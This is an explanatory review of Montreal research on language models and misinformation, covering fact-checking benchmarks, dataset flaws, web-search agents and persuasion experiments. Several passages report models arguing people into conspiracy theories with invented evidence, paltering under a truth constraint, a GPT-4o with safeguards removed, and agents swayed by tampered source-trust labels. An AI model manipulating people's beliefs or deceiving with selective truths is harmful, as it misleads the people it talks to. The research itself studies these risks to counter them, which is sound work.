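# Research at Mila on language models and misinformation: the work of Rabbany, Godbout and Pelrine

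## The researchers, their aims and the terms they use

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help a reader check a doubtful claim, but they can also write false claims that read as well as true ones. Since 2023 a group of researchers in Montreal has studied both uses, with a focus on politics and elections. Three people have co-written much of the work: Reihaneh Rabbany, a computer scientist; Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist; and Kellin Pelrine, an AI safety researcher who did his doctorate under the other two. Their common base has been Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and the Complex Data Lab, which Rabbany heads at McGill University. The group has tested how well models tell true claims from false ones, run experiments on using models to change people's beliefs, and built a public fact-checking tool.

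### People, institutions and money

Rabbany came to misinformation research from network science and data mining, the study of large sets of interconnected data. She earned her doctorate at the University of Alberta and worked at Carnegie Mellon before becoming an assistant professor at McGill, according to Mila's profile *Reihaneh Rabbany*. She has held a research chair from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, since 2018, going by the date on CIFAR's page *Reihaneh Rabbany*. Godbout is a professor at the Université de Montréal and an associate academic member of Mila. His website lists legislative institutions and the effect of generative AI on political attitudes among his interests.

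Pelrine has master's degrees in economics and applied mathematics as well as his doctorate. In much of his other research, he looks for ways to make AI systems fail, including strategies that beat superhuman programs at the board game Go and methods that remove the safeguards from commercial language models. He now leads the technical work on frontier safety at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, according to FAR.AI's *Kellin Pelrine*. Mila's *Kellin Pelrine* lists him as an alumnus.

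Rabbany and Godbout began working together on misinformation in 2020, before they studied chatbots, with a two-year CIFAR grant (Brooks, 2025, *Reihaneh Rabbany, Mila*). Their early joint papers were about polarization during a political campaign and predicting which party Twitter users support. In 2023 they and Pelrine published a study of how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, detects misinformation.

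The Complex Data Lab describes itself as a group of faculty, researchers and students from McGill, the Université de Montréal and Mila, and students are first authors of many of its papers. The three researchers do not write every paper together. Godbout did not work on the 2021 paper on simple detectors that began this line of work. Rabbany is not an author of a 2025 test of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, according to the author lists in Godbout's *Current Research*. Thomas Costello and Pelrine are the first two authors on the experiments on conspiracy theories, which they ran with David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who had earlier written about the psychology of fake news. Rabbany, Godbout and Pelrine all co-authored the paper on CrediBench, a dataset for rating the reliability of websites, but its first authors are Emma Kondrup and Sebastian Sabry, and several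 other co-authors work at Oxford.

Public bodies have funded much of this research. Academica reports in *McGill, UMontréal partner on project that uses AI to combat online misinformation* that the Canadian government gave the Université de Montréal $292,000 for a fact-checking tool that works inside a web browser. For the website dataset, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *CrediBench* a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute and its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and support from CIFAR and from IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research consortium. Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, lists Pelrine as a grantee of its programme on trustworthy AI in *Kellin Pelrine*.

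### Terms and measures

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. If a firm invents a bogus cure to sell pills, it produces disinformation, but a man who forwards the claim to his sister because he believes it spreads only misinformation. In *Online Influence Campaigns*, the group's survey of the field, Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from a narrower definition, in which people spread misinformation without intending harm. They conclude, however, that the inaccuracy matters more than the motive for anyone trying to limit the damage. They also use the term malinformation for true material that someone leaks or distorts to do harm, such as private emails stolen from a campaign.

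A claim's veracity is how true it is, which can be expressed as a label (true, false, unverified) or a score. The group's public fact-checking tool is also called Veracity, with a capital letter.

To compare detectors, researchers need a score, and plain accuracy is a poor one when most claims in a test are true. Suppose a test holds 90 true claims and 10 false ones. A program that answers "true" every time is right in 90 per cent of cases and has caught nothing. The F1 score is stricter. For each class it is

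F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the members of the class that the program found, FP the items it put there wrongly, and FN the members it missed. The lazy program scores 0.95 on the true class and 0 on the false class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, here 0.47. A second program catches 6 of the 10 false claims and wrongly flags 4 true ones. Its accuracy is 92 per cent, barely better, but its macro F1 is 0.78. Papers often multiply the figure by 100.

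Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches "90 per cent sure" to fifty verdicts, about 45 of them should be correct. If only 30 are, the model is overconfident and will mislead a reader who trusts the number. *Ambiguity-Aware Evaluation for Automated Fact-Checking*, which Mila lists among Rabbany's publications, documents this kind of fault. Across five sets of test claims, fact-checking systems grew more confident when their evidence conflicted.

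Abstention means that a model declines to judge a claim it is unsure about. For example, a model that judges 70 of 100 claims correctly might abstain on the 30 it is least sure of and get 60 of the other 70 right. Its accuracy on the claims it judges would rise to 86 per cent, but 30 claims would get no verdict. How much abstention is useful depends on the information available to the model. When Kondrup and colleagues asked a language model to rate the credibility of websites from their names alone, it gave no rating for 20 to 40 per cent of them. With web search, that share fell to about 5 per cent.

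### Simple models and flawed data

By 2021 researchers had built complex detectors for false stories on social media. Some combined the text of a post with its replies, others with the network of users who spread it or with objects in its pictures. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) tested whether this complexity was needed. They took nine general-purpose language models, small by today's standards (4 million to 468 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained each a little further on labelled examples without tuning the training settings. They then compared the results with the best published scores on the same datasets.

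The table compares the best specialised detector on each test with RoBERTa, one of the stronger of the nine models. The PHEME dataset contains tweets about nine news events. PolitiFact and GossipCop are fact-checking sites whose verdicts provide the labels for news articles. Twitter16 is a collection of tweets about rumours.

| Test (macro F1) | Best specialised detector | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
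| PHEME, true or false | 82.5 | 93.2 |
| PHEME, true, false or unverified | 66.7 | 87.7 |
| GossipCop | 85.0 | 92.8 |
| PolitiFact | 92.8 | 86.7 |
| Twitter16, four classes | 92.4 | 84.8 |
| PHEME, event absent from training | 51.3 | 29.0 |

On known topics, a plain language model often did better, sometimes by twenty points. The important exception is the last row, where the models trained on four events and were tested on tweets about a fifth, the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris. All nine did badly, and the smallest scored highest, at 36.5. Pelrine and colleagues think the models had learned the topics of their training tweets and little that applied to a new event. Such a detector might help contain a conspiracy theory already in circulation, but it would be of little use at the start of a new crisis.

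They also found flaws in the data. A tweet's identification number encodes roughly when someone posted it, which should be almost useless for judging whether the tweet is true. Yet a simple classifier that saw only the first three digits of that number scored 80.1 on Twitter15, a sister dataset of Twitter16, where chance would give about 25 and the best detector scored 91.0. On Twitter16 it came close to the best detector. The Complex Data Lab attributes this flaw to the datasets' makers gathering the real and fake examples at different times. Some words also predicted the labels. In Twitter16 the name "Steve" almost guaranteed the label "false", because one false story about Steve Jobs appeared a dozen times word for word and five more times with small changes.

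A model can use such accidents to score well without being able to tell true from false. Pelrine and colleagues proposed running the digit test on every new dataset, and replacing the true tweets with others from the same weeks as the false ones. Newer models have overtaken those of 2021, so the 2021 scores are a poor guide to current systems. The warning about data remains more relevant, and the group returned to it in 2025 with a review of 75 datasets.

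### What the group is trying to counter

Detecting false tweets addresses one part of a larger problem, which Musulan and colleagues call "inauthentic, societal-scale manipulation" by malicious actors. Activity is inauthentic when the people behind it coordinate to deceive an audience, even if the content is true. Manipulation works through deception or without the target's awareness, whereas persuasion offers reasons or information and coercion uses threats. The actors may be governments, political parties, hired firms, ideological groups or people seeking money.

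Their strategies combine a type of content with a means of delivery. The content may be an invented news article, a deepfake, a rumour, or a distorted true story. Delivery usually depends on networks of fake people and fake websites that support one another's claims. Some accounts are automated, and paid staff run others. They can flood a hashtag until its original subject disappears, pose as a grassroots movement, or report an opponent's posts so often that the platform removes them. Campaigns also publish pages on topics for which a search returns little, then urge people on social media to look those topics up. A model that searches the web to check facts could find the planted pages too.

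Musulan and colleagues sort the weaknesses that campaigns exploit into three levels. Some are structural, such as free speech and recommendation algorithms that spread a post regardless of its truth. Others are social, because people gather with others who share their politics and rarely challenge a claim that suits the group. The rest are psychological, such as people's readiness to believe what confirms their existing views. The levels reinforce one another, because a platform that connects people by common interest also creates the closed groups in which false claims thrive.

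Before the 2016 US presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as left-wing and right-wing Americans and attacked Hillary Clinton from both sides, while the firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to profile voters for Donald Trump's campaign. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that began in 2022, bought web addresses closely resembling those of the *Washington Post* and other outlets, and filled the sites with articles against support for Ukraine. One of its plans called for 50,000 comments a month across 20 regions of Ukraine. For the 2024 US election, the survey relies on Microsoft's threat reports. A Russian group staged a video accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run and released it through a fake San Francisco news site created only days earlier. Iranian hackers targeted a campaign official with an email from a former adviser's hijacked account,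 and Chinese accounts impersonated both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

This is much stronger evidence of the campaigns' effort than of their effect. Whether the 2016 campaigns changed votes remains in dispute, and the survey lists Doppelganger's targets but has no measurements of its reach. AI also played a smaller part than the alarm about it might suggest. Several groups tried AI-generated content in 2024, and a number of them went back to the crude edits and false captions that had worked before. Musulan and colleagues concluded that, as of January 2025, AI was not yet integral to such campaigns. They expected that to change and wrote at length about the danger that AI with human-level or greater abilities could manipulate people at scale, but they based that discussion on argument and other people's forecasts.

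The researchers' first remedy is a tool that verifies information as it spreads, and they name misinformation detection as a core objective of the lab. The Doppelganger case suggests a limit to this approach. The campaign's planners asked for "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information", and a tool that checks claims one at a time could rate much of such material as true. Detecting the fake newspaper that carries the material is a separate task, closer to rating websites than to rating individual claims.

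### The link to AI for epistemics

"AI for epistemics" is a recent name for work that uses or shapes AI to help people and institutions form more accurate beliefs. One of its founding texts, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, starts from the possibility that AI could do almost all economically relevant work. Such AI would change how researchers find new facts, how forecasters make predictions and how information travels through society. On this view, important decisions should rest on informed, unbiased beliefs that take in as much of the evidence as practical, and it is worth steering AI towards this goal before the change arrives.

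Pelrine describes his own aim in similar terms on his website, where he says he wants AI to be a strongly positive force on "our ability to find reliable information and build knowledge". The closest documented link to this aim is the paper *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose thirty authors include Rabbany, Godbout and, listed last, Pelrine. It describes three ways in which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: by persuading and manipulating people, by doing thinking they would otherwise do themselves, and through feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that both people and machines draw on. Yang and colleagues also hold that AI could improve matters a great deal, though not by default.

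The Montreal studies serve some of these aims directly. The fact-checking work is meant to give people better information, and the work on uncertainty is meant to make a model's stated confidence trustworthy. One of the persuasion experiments tested whether telling a model to use only accurate claims would keep it from promoting conspiracy theories. The studies do not cover other parts of the programme. Godbout's list of recent joint papers includes none on AI forecasting or on AI that makes scientific discoveries, two of the changes that concern Forethought most.

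## Benchmark tests of whether models can tell true claims from false

The small models of 2021 did badly on news events missing from their training data. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had learned from far more text, so it might be able to judge an unfamiliar claim from general knowledge. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on three datasets in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study and its 2024 follow-ups, so the scores are out of date, but the faults the group found in the tests still matter when interpreting newer scores.

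### GPT-4 and the LIAR-New dataset

The researchers had GPT-4 rate each statement using three different prompts. The first used a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the second, a binary prompt, called for 0 or 1. The third, "uncertainty-enabled" prompt was also binary, but with an instruction to answer 0.5 if the model was unsure or the statement lacked context. The team added this prompt after noticing that GPT-4 sometimes answered 0.5 even when told to choose between 0 and 1.

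The team began with LIAR, a widely used set of nearly 13,000 short political statements that PolitiFact had checked. With the binary prompt, GPT-4 classified 66.5 per cent of the test statements correctly, against 62 per cent for the best earlier method. But GPT-4's training data might have included LIAR's verdicts. The team therefore built LIAR-New from 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and mid-November 2022, after the period covered by most of GPT-4's training data. PolitiFact uses six grades, from "pants on fire" to "true", and the team counts the lower three as false. Two of the researchers, both native French speakers, translated every statement into French by hand.

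LIAR-New also labels each statement by whether it can be checked. A statement is Possible if its claim is clear on its own. "Senator X is against the $15 million cut" is Hard, because a checker may or may not be able to work out which cut it means. "The senator said the earth is flat" is Impossible, because it could refer to any senator. The final count was 927 Possible, 581 Hard and 449 Impossible. These labels involve judgement. In a first attempt with only two categories, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements, so the team added the middle category and a third annotator and started again. Even then, 342 statements were labelled Possible by one annotator and Impossible by another, and the team had to review or discuss each of them.

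The table compares GPT-4 on the binary prompt with RoBERTa, the older model from the 2021 study, which the team had trained on LIAR.

| LIAR-New statements | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 macro F1 | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 57.3 |
| Hard | 74.0 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| Impossible | 71.0 | 58.5 | 83.6 | 71.5 |
| All | 81.2 | 68.8 | 75.8 | 64.0 |

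An Impossible statement does not contain enough information for anyone to judge it. A model that relies on knowledge should do worse on such statements, as GPT-4 did. RoBERTa did best on them, probably because it had learned which words and topics go with PolitiFact's "false" verdicts. Those patterns help it classify other PolitiFact statements but have little to do with the facts. This explanation also fits the results of a test on English articles from 20 fact-checking sites, sorted into four classes, where RoBERTa's macro F1 was only 26.8 and GPT-4's was 42.8.

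The accuracy figures overstate performance because 1,663 of the 1,957 statements count as false. A program that always answered "false" would be right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for GPT-4. But its F1 would be 0.92 on the false class (2 × 1,663 / (2 × 1,663 + 294)) and 0 on the true class, giving a macro F1 of about 46 on the 100-point scale, far below GPT-4's 68.8.

GPT-4's macro F1 fell to 61.8 in French. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the model assumes a different context in each language, so that "the president" may mean the American president in English and the French one in French. The scores give this idea little support. Possible statements, which need no guessing about context, should have lost the least, but with the binary prompt they lost 7.6 points, while Impossible statements lost 5.0.

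Results also changed when OpenAI updated GPT-4. With the same binary prompt, its accuracy on the older LIAR test dropped from 66.5 per cent for the March 2023 version to 56.0 per cent for the June version. In *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation*, Vergho, Godbout and colleagues (2024) found that the cheaper GPT-3.5 was even less stable. Its macro F1 on LIAR-New ranged from 44.1 to 63.2, depending on the version and the wording of the prompt. Zephyr-7b, a small model that anyone can download, reached 63.2, close to the 65.5 that GPT-4 scored when prompted to give an explanation before its answer.

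### Letting the model decline

With the uncertainty-enabled prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on LIAR-New rose to 92.3 per cent and its macro F1 to 76.8, but these scores exclude 906 statements on which it gave no verdict. Of these, 306 were labelled Impossible and 352 Hard, which is roughly what one would want. The annotators had considered the other 248 clear enough to check.

On the binary prompt, GPT-4 gave about 1,590 right verdicts and 370 wrong ones. When it could abstain, it gave verdicts on only about 54 per cent of statements, with about 970 right and 80 wrong. Abstaining therefore avoided about 290 mistakes but lost about 620 correct answers. That may suit someone deciding whether to share a post, who loses little from "not sure" and could be badly misled by a wrong verdict. A platform that has to sort every post would get no help with nearly half of them. On the older LIAR test, GPT-4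 abstained more often, declining to judge 914 of 1,267 statements.

Some of the declined statements need only one more fact. In *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection*, Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 ask the user for the missing detail, such as who was speaking, and its macro F1 on Hard and Impossible statements rose from 71.8 to 85.4. However, the "user" was a second copy of GPT-4 with access to PolitiFact's article, and the system still resolved only 23 per cent of the statements.

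Abstention also depends on how well the model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. In *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to state its confidence and to score the same statement several times. On LIAR, combining the two signals gave an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.076, compared with 0.139 for the best method that used repetition alone.

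Chatbot users rarely see a model's confidence score and have to go by its tone. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) measured how assertive a model's wording is. For example, "it is certain that" is more assertive than "there is a possibility that". The researchers collected human ratings of 800 texts, trained a version of GPT-4o to reproduce them, and ran it on GPT-4's explanations of its LIAR verdicts. The correlation between assertiveness and GPT-4's own confidence score was only 0.3, and many explanations sounded sure when the score was low. In a survey, 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of a sample of explanations. Their ratings agreed fairly well with those of the trained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.59) and hardly at all with GPT-4's confidence (0.15). The 0.15 is partly a result of the survey's design, because the team had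 GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, regardless of GPT-4's confidence, and showed people a mixture. The 0.3 correlation is better evidence that tone follows confidence only loosely, but it does not measure whether the tone is too strong on average. The researchers did not test whether a more assertive tone changed what people believed.

### Adding web search

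The 2023 study included a rough test of how much outside evidence could help. The researchers gave GPT-4 the PolitiFact article about each statement. Macro F1 was 90.7 with the verdict removed from the article and 98.6 with it left in. A working system has to find its own evidence, and there may be no such article about a new rumour.

Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, built a system that does its own searching. It uses two language models and works like this:

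1. The main model, which has no internet access, receives the statement. Its instructions are to write out its analysis and to begin a line with the word "SEARCH" whenever it wants to look something up.
2. A program copies the query and passes it to a search tool. The tool never sees the original statement, so the main model has to break the claim into questions that make sense alone. To check a claim comparing oil prices, for example, it first asked for the price in June 2008.
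3. The search tool returns a summary of what it found. In one version a commercial service from the company Cohere does both jobs. In the other, GPT-3.5 summarises the top ten results from the search engine DuckDuckGo.
4. The main model reads the summary and either searches again or gives a verdict of true or false. It usually searched once or twice.

The team tested six main models on a sample of 588 LIAR-New statements, using Cohere's search and running each test five times.

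| Main model | Macro F1 without search | Macro F1 with search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 58.4 ± 6.4 | 57.5 ± 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 52.9 ± 7.6 | 58.6 ± 7.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 ± 5.8 | 64.7 ± 5.3 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 (100 statements) | 47.8 ± 9.2 | 68.3 ± 14.5 | +20.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 58.9 ± 7.7 | 71.7 ± 4.5 | +12.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 ± 3.6 | 71.3 ± 6.6 | +7.2 |

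The paper's largest reported gain, up to 20 points, is also its least reliable. To save money, the team tested that version of GPT-4 on only 100 statements, and the intervals with and without search overlap. The score without search, 47.8, is also oddly low, barely above what labelling every statement false would score. Vergho and colleagues found that the same version scored 65.3 on LIAR-New without search when given a different prompt. The 12.8-point gain for GPT-4 Turbo is more trustworthy. That model's training data already covered the period of the statements, so search evidently helps even when a model has been trained on the relevant news.

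The best search score was about 19 points below the 90.7 that GPT-4 scored when given PolitiFact's own articles. The versions and samples differ, and PolitiFact wrote each article to justify the grade that the test uses. Still, much of the difficulty seems to be in finding good evidence rather than reading it.

The agent used PolitiFact more than any other source. With GPT-3.5 it did so 10,475 times, against 2,924 for Wikipedia, the next most used, so it may have just been looking up the answers. When Tian and colleagues blocked PolitiFact in the DuckDuckGo version, GPT-3.5's score stayed at 60.3 and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 70.3 to 66.9, still well above its score without search. The agent could still use other fact-checking sites, so this test only partly shows how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

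On a scale from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right), the agent's sources averaged −0.54, a slight lean to the left. GPT-4 rated the statements as favouring the right by an average of 0.53 if true. The team found no clear link between the slant of the sources and the agent's mistakes.

Search did not improve results on Possible statements, and it worsened some models' results when the missing detail was the speaker or the place. Tian and colleagues suspect that a model without search defaults to an American setting, which is usually right for PolitiFact, while a search can turn up some other country or person. Search also lowered GPT-3.5's score from 75.9 to 71.0 on FEVER-v2, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, which was probably in the models' training data. When the agent could search only Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 scored about 50 on the political claims in LIAR-New, ten points lower than with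 the open web.

### Faults in the tests themselves

These scores are meaningful only if the test statements can be judged and the labels are right. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) checked both conditions across the field in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. They collected 75 datasets and closely examined 45, of which 36 are made up of short claims and 9 of longer paragraphs.

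The group first checked the datasets for accidental clues to the labels. They trained a simple classifier using only the 40 most common words in each dataset, and for twelve datasets it predicted the labels far better than it should have. In TruthSeeker2023, a large collection of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labeled "false", while tweets containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled "true". A detector trained on such data could learn to classify any mention of politics as false. The dates of posts also predicted the labels in several datasets, including Twitter15 and Twitter16, where the group had found the same fault in 2021.

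Ambiguity was a more widespread problem. Eight people and an AI annotator judged samples from 29 claim datasets, and all nine concluded that at least half of the claims could not be properly assessed without a search. Even with search, most of the datasets failed a lenient standard that allowed up to a quarter of the claims to be uncheckable. LIAR-New failed, although it passed the tests for telltale words and dates. A model's lead of two or three points on such data may be due only to luck on unanswerable items.

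The third fault makes models look worse than they are. The researchers had two experts read GPT-4's reasoning on 100 LIAR-New statements where the model, using search, had disagreed with the label. The experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. For instance, PolitiFact had rated one statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the statement itself was true and did not mention the video. Among 100 verdicts that matched the label, both experts rejected the reasoning in only one. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy and F1 give a lower bound on the performance of such systems but are a poor guide to the upper bound. The experts' judgements were uncertain, since they agreed only 60 per cent of the time before discussion. Even so, the finding weakens the group's own rankings of models, which rely on the same kind of label. The guide recommends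 that researchers read at least 25 right and 25 wrong answers in every study before trusting its totals.

Xiao and Mayer (2023), working outside the group, had reached a similar view in *SoK*. They surveyed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection and found that the test data often did not resemble what online platforms face.

### Models since 2025

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of later models. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, including some with built-in reasoning and web search, on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Standard models had macro F1 scores of only about 10 to 30 out of 100. Reasoning improved performance little, and web search improved it moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles are freely available online.

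These scores are much lower than GPT-4's 68.8, but the task was harder. The models had to pick the exact grade out of six, and calling a "half true" claim "mostly true" counted as an error, so the low scores do not mean that the models usually confused true with false.

When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, scores rose sharply, reaching 90 for GPT-4o. They argue for giving models curated evidence and say that more capable models alone may not solve fact-checking. The experiment only weakly supports that forecast. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the right entry and copying it. The result shows that models can match a claim to an existing fact-check, which is useful because false claims recur, but it provides little evidence about how they handle new claims.

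The models that searched the web cited sources with what DeVerna and colleagues call a strong liberal bias, while Tian's team found only a slight lean in the Montreal agent. The teams measured bias differently. Tian's team used a rating organisation's assessment of each site, and DeVerna's used the party of the Twitter users who shared it, which reflects a site's audience more than its content.

A newer problem is that search agents can be swayed by the reliability ratings their designers attach to sources. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swapped the "high" and "low" trust labels without changing a word of the evidence. The models became less confident when trust fell, as they should. But the swap also changed 4 to 23 per cent of the confident verdicts of two small Qwen3 models, and up to half of those of Veri-R1,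 a model trained to check claims. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", though some were from "supported" to "refuted". An attacker who could tamper with the ratings could therefore change some verdicts without planting false evidence. Neither this study nor DeVerna's covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

Checking claims can also be expensive, which accuracy scores don't measure. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven leading models write misleading news articles, then had an AI agent with web search check them. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), calls for tests of how much harm a detector can prevent on a fixed budget.

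## Experiments on how AI changes what people believe

An accurate fact-check does little good if it changes nobody's mind, and a language model that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. In 2026, Costello, Pelrine, Godbout and others tested whether models can do both in four online experiments with 3,996 Americans. The first version of their paper, from January, had three experiments and 2,724 participants. The revised version adds a fourth experiment with newer models.

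### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

All four experiments follow the same steps:

1. Each participant names a conspiracy theory they are unsure about and explains why they partly believe and partly doubt it.
2. They rate their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answer between 25 and 75 continue.
3. A random draw assigns them to a chatbot with instructions to argue either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). They usually send four or five messages over five to ten minutes.
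4. They rate their belief again.
5. Anyone in the bunking group then reads a notice that the AI may have used false information. A second chatbot, which has the full transcript, rebuts the false claims one by one, and the participant gives a third rating.

The team chose people who were unsure because their belief could rise or fall. Someone who started at 95 could hardly become more convinced, so bunking would appear to have little effect however good the arguments were.

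The first three studies used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Study | Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard, free to invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.55 | −10.98 |

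In the first two studies, arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, although debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference.

The corrections lowered belief to below its level before the bunking, but conditions were unusually good. The corrections came within minutes, from a model that was given both the conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and participants already knew that the first chatbot might have misled them. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home is unlikely to get that kind of help.

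### The truth constraint and paltering

Study 3 added a truth constraint, which told the model to persuade only with accurate claims. Under this constraint, bunking lost almost two thirds of its effect, while debunking worked about as well as before.

The constraint worked in two ways. In 14.8 per cent of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest it did argue for the theory, but less persuasively. The team puts the drop down largely to the first effect, but its own figures suggest that the second mattered at least as much. For the overall average to be 4.55, the conversations in which the model complied must have raised belief by about 7.8 points:

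(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

Weaker arguments thus account for roughly 4 of the 7.35 points lost since Study 2, and changing sides for the other 3.

A rise of 7.8 points is still substantial for a model that is supposed to use only accurate claims. The team attributes this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model could point out that NASA erased its original tapes of the first Moon landing and leave out that broadcasters' recordings survive. Even in Studies 1 and 2, where GPT-4o was free to lie, it relied mostly on accurate claims. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, close to the averages for all bunking conversations.

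Paltering can get past a tool that checks claims one at a time, as can the realistic material in Russia's Doppelganger campaign. To catch the Moon landing argument, a checker would have to identify what the argument leaves out.

The evidence on the truth constraint is weaker than the evidence on bunking itself. The team recruited people for Study 2 and Study 3 separately instead of randomly assigning them, and the Study 3 group was about 11 years younger on average. The team also didn't preregister a separate plan for Study 3, so it labels those results exploratory. Still, debunking changed the younger group's beliefs about as much as the older group's, so it is unlikely that the younger group was simply harder to persuade. The accuracy ratings are also uncertain because they come from another AI system, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searched the web and scored each claim individually.

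### Newer models and what people would share

In Study 4, 1,272 people talked with one of four models then among the most advanced. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the team told the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Share of its claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
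| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 per cent. The other three models did as the team asked, and when told to debunk the theory they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude moved people most, though its share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini, another sign that persuasion does not depend on the amount of lying. The results show that a developer can build a capable model that mostly declines this task, and that three of the four developers had not done so as of early 2026. Newer versions have since replaced all four models, so the results do not show how any company's current chatbot would behave.

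Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking affected sharing more than bunking did. It cut the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would share one against it by 22.2 points. Bunking by the three compliant models raised the proportion willing to share a supporting post by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. The team suggests that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

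In conversations where the model complied, debunking changed sharing about three times as much as bunking did. Across all conversations the ratio is 28, mostly because of GPT-5.2's refusals. Both ratios are based on posts that nobody published.

The team pooled all four studies to find which people AI influences most. People who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Political identification and age made no reliable difference. The team gives conflicting accounts of which chatbot people preferred. In the summary, participants rated the bunking AI as more informative and collaborative, but in the pooled analysis they rated the debunking AI better overall. Until the team resolves this, the study only weakly supports the idea that people trust a misleading chatbot more.

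### How far the results reach

None of the four studies has a control group that talked about something unrelated. Random assignment still makes the gap between the two groups reliable (25.7 points in Study 1), but it is less clear how much of it comes from bunking and how much from debunking. If just thinking about a theory for a few minutes lowered belief by 2 points, the true effects in Study 1 would be +15.6 for bunking and −10.1 for debunking, and bunking would have the larger effect.

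The team defends the design by citing an earlier experiment that did have such a group. In that study, published in *Science* in 2024, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the study, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistent rules for screening participants and a coding error that had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected data, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cover 2,094 people and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper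 that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The errors therefore seem to affect details more than the main finding.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking on 1,802 Republicans who already endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Tailored conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than either an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The strongest believers changed most. No matching experiment has tested whether bunking can win over firm sceptics or harden existing believers, and the researchers who ran the conspiracy experiments name both as next steps.

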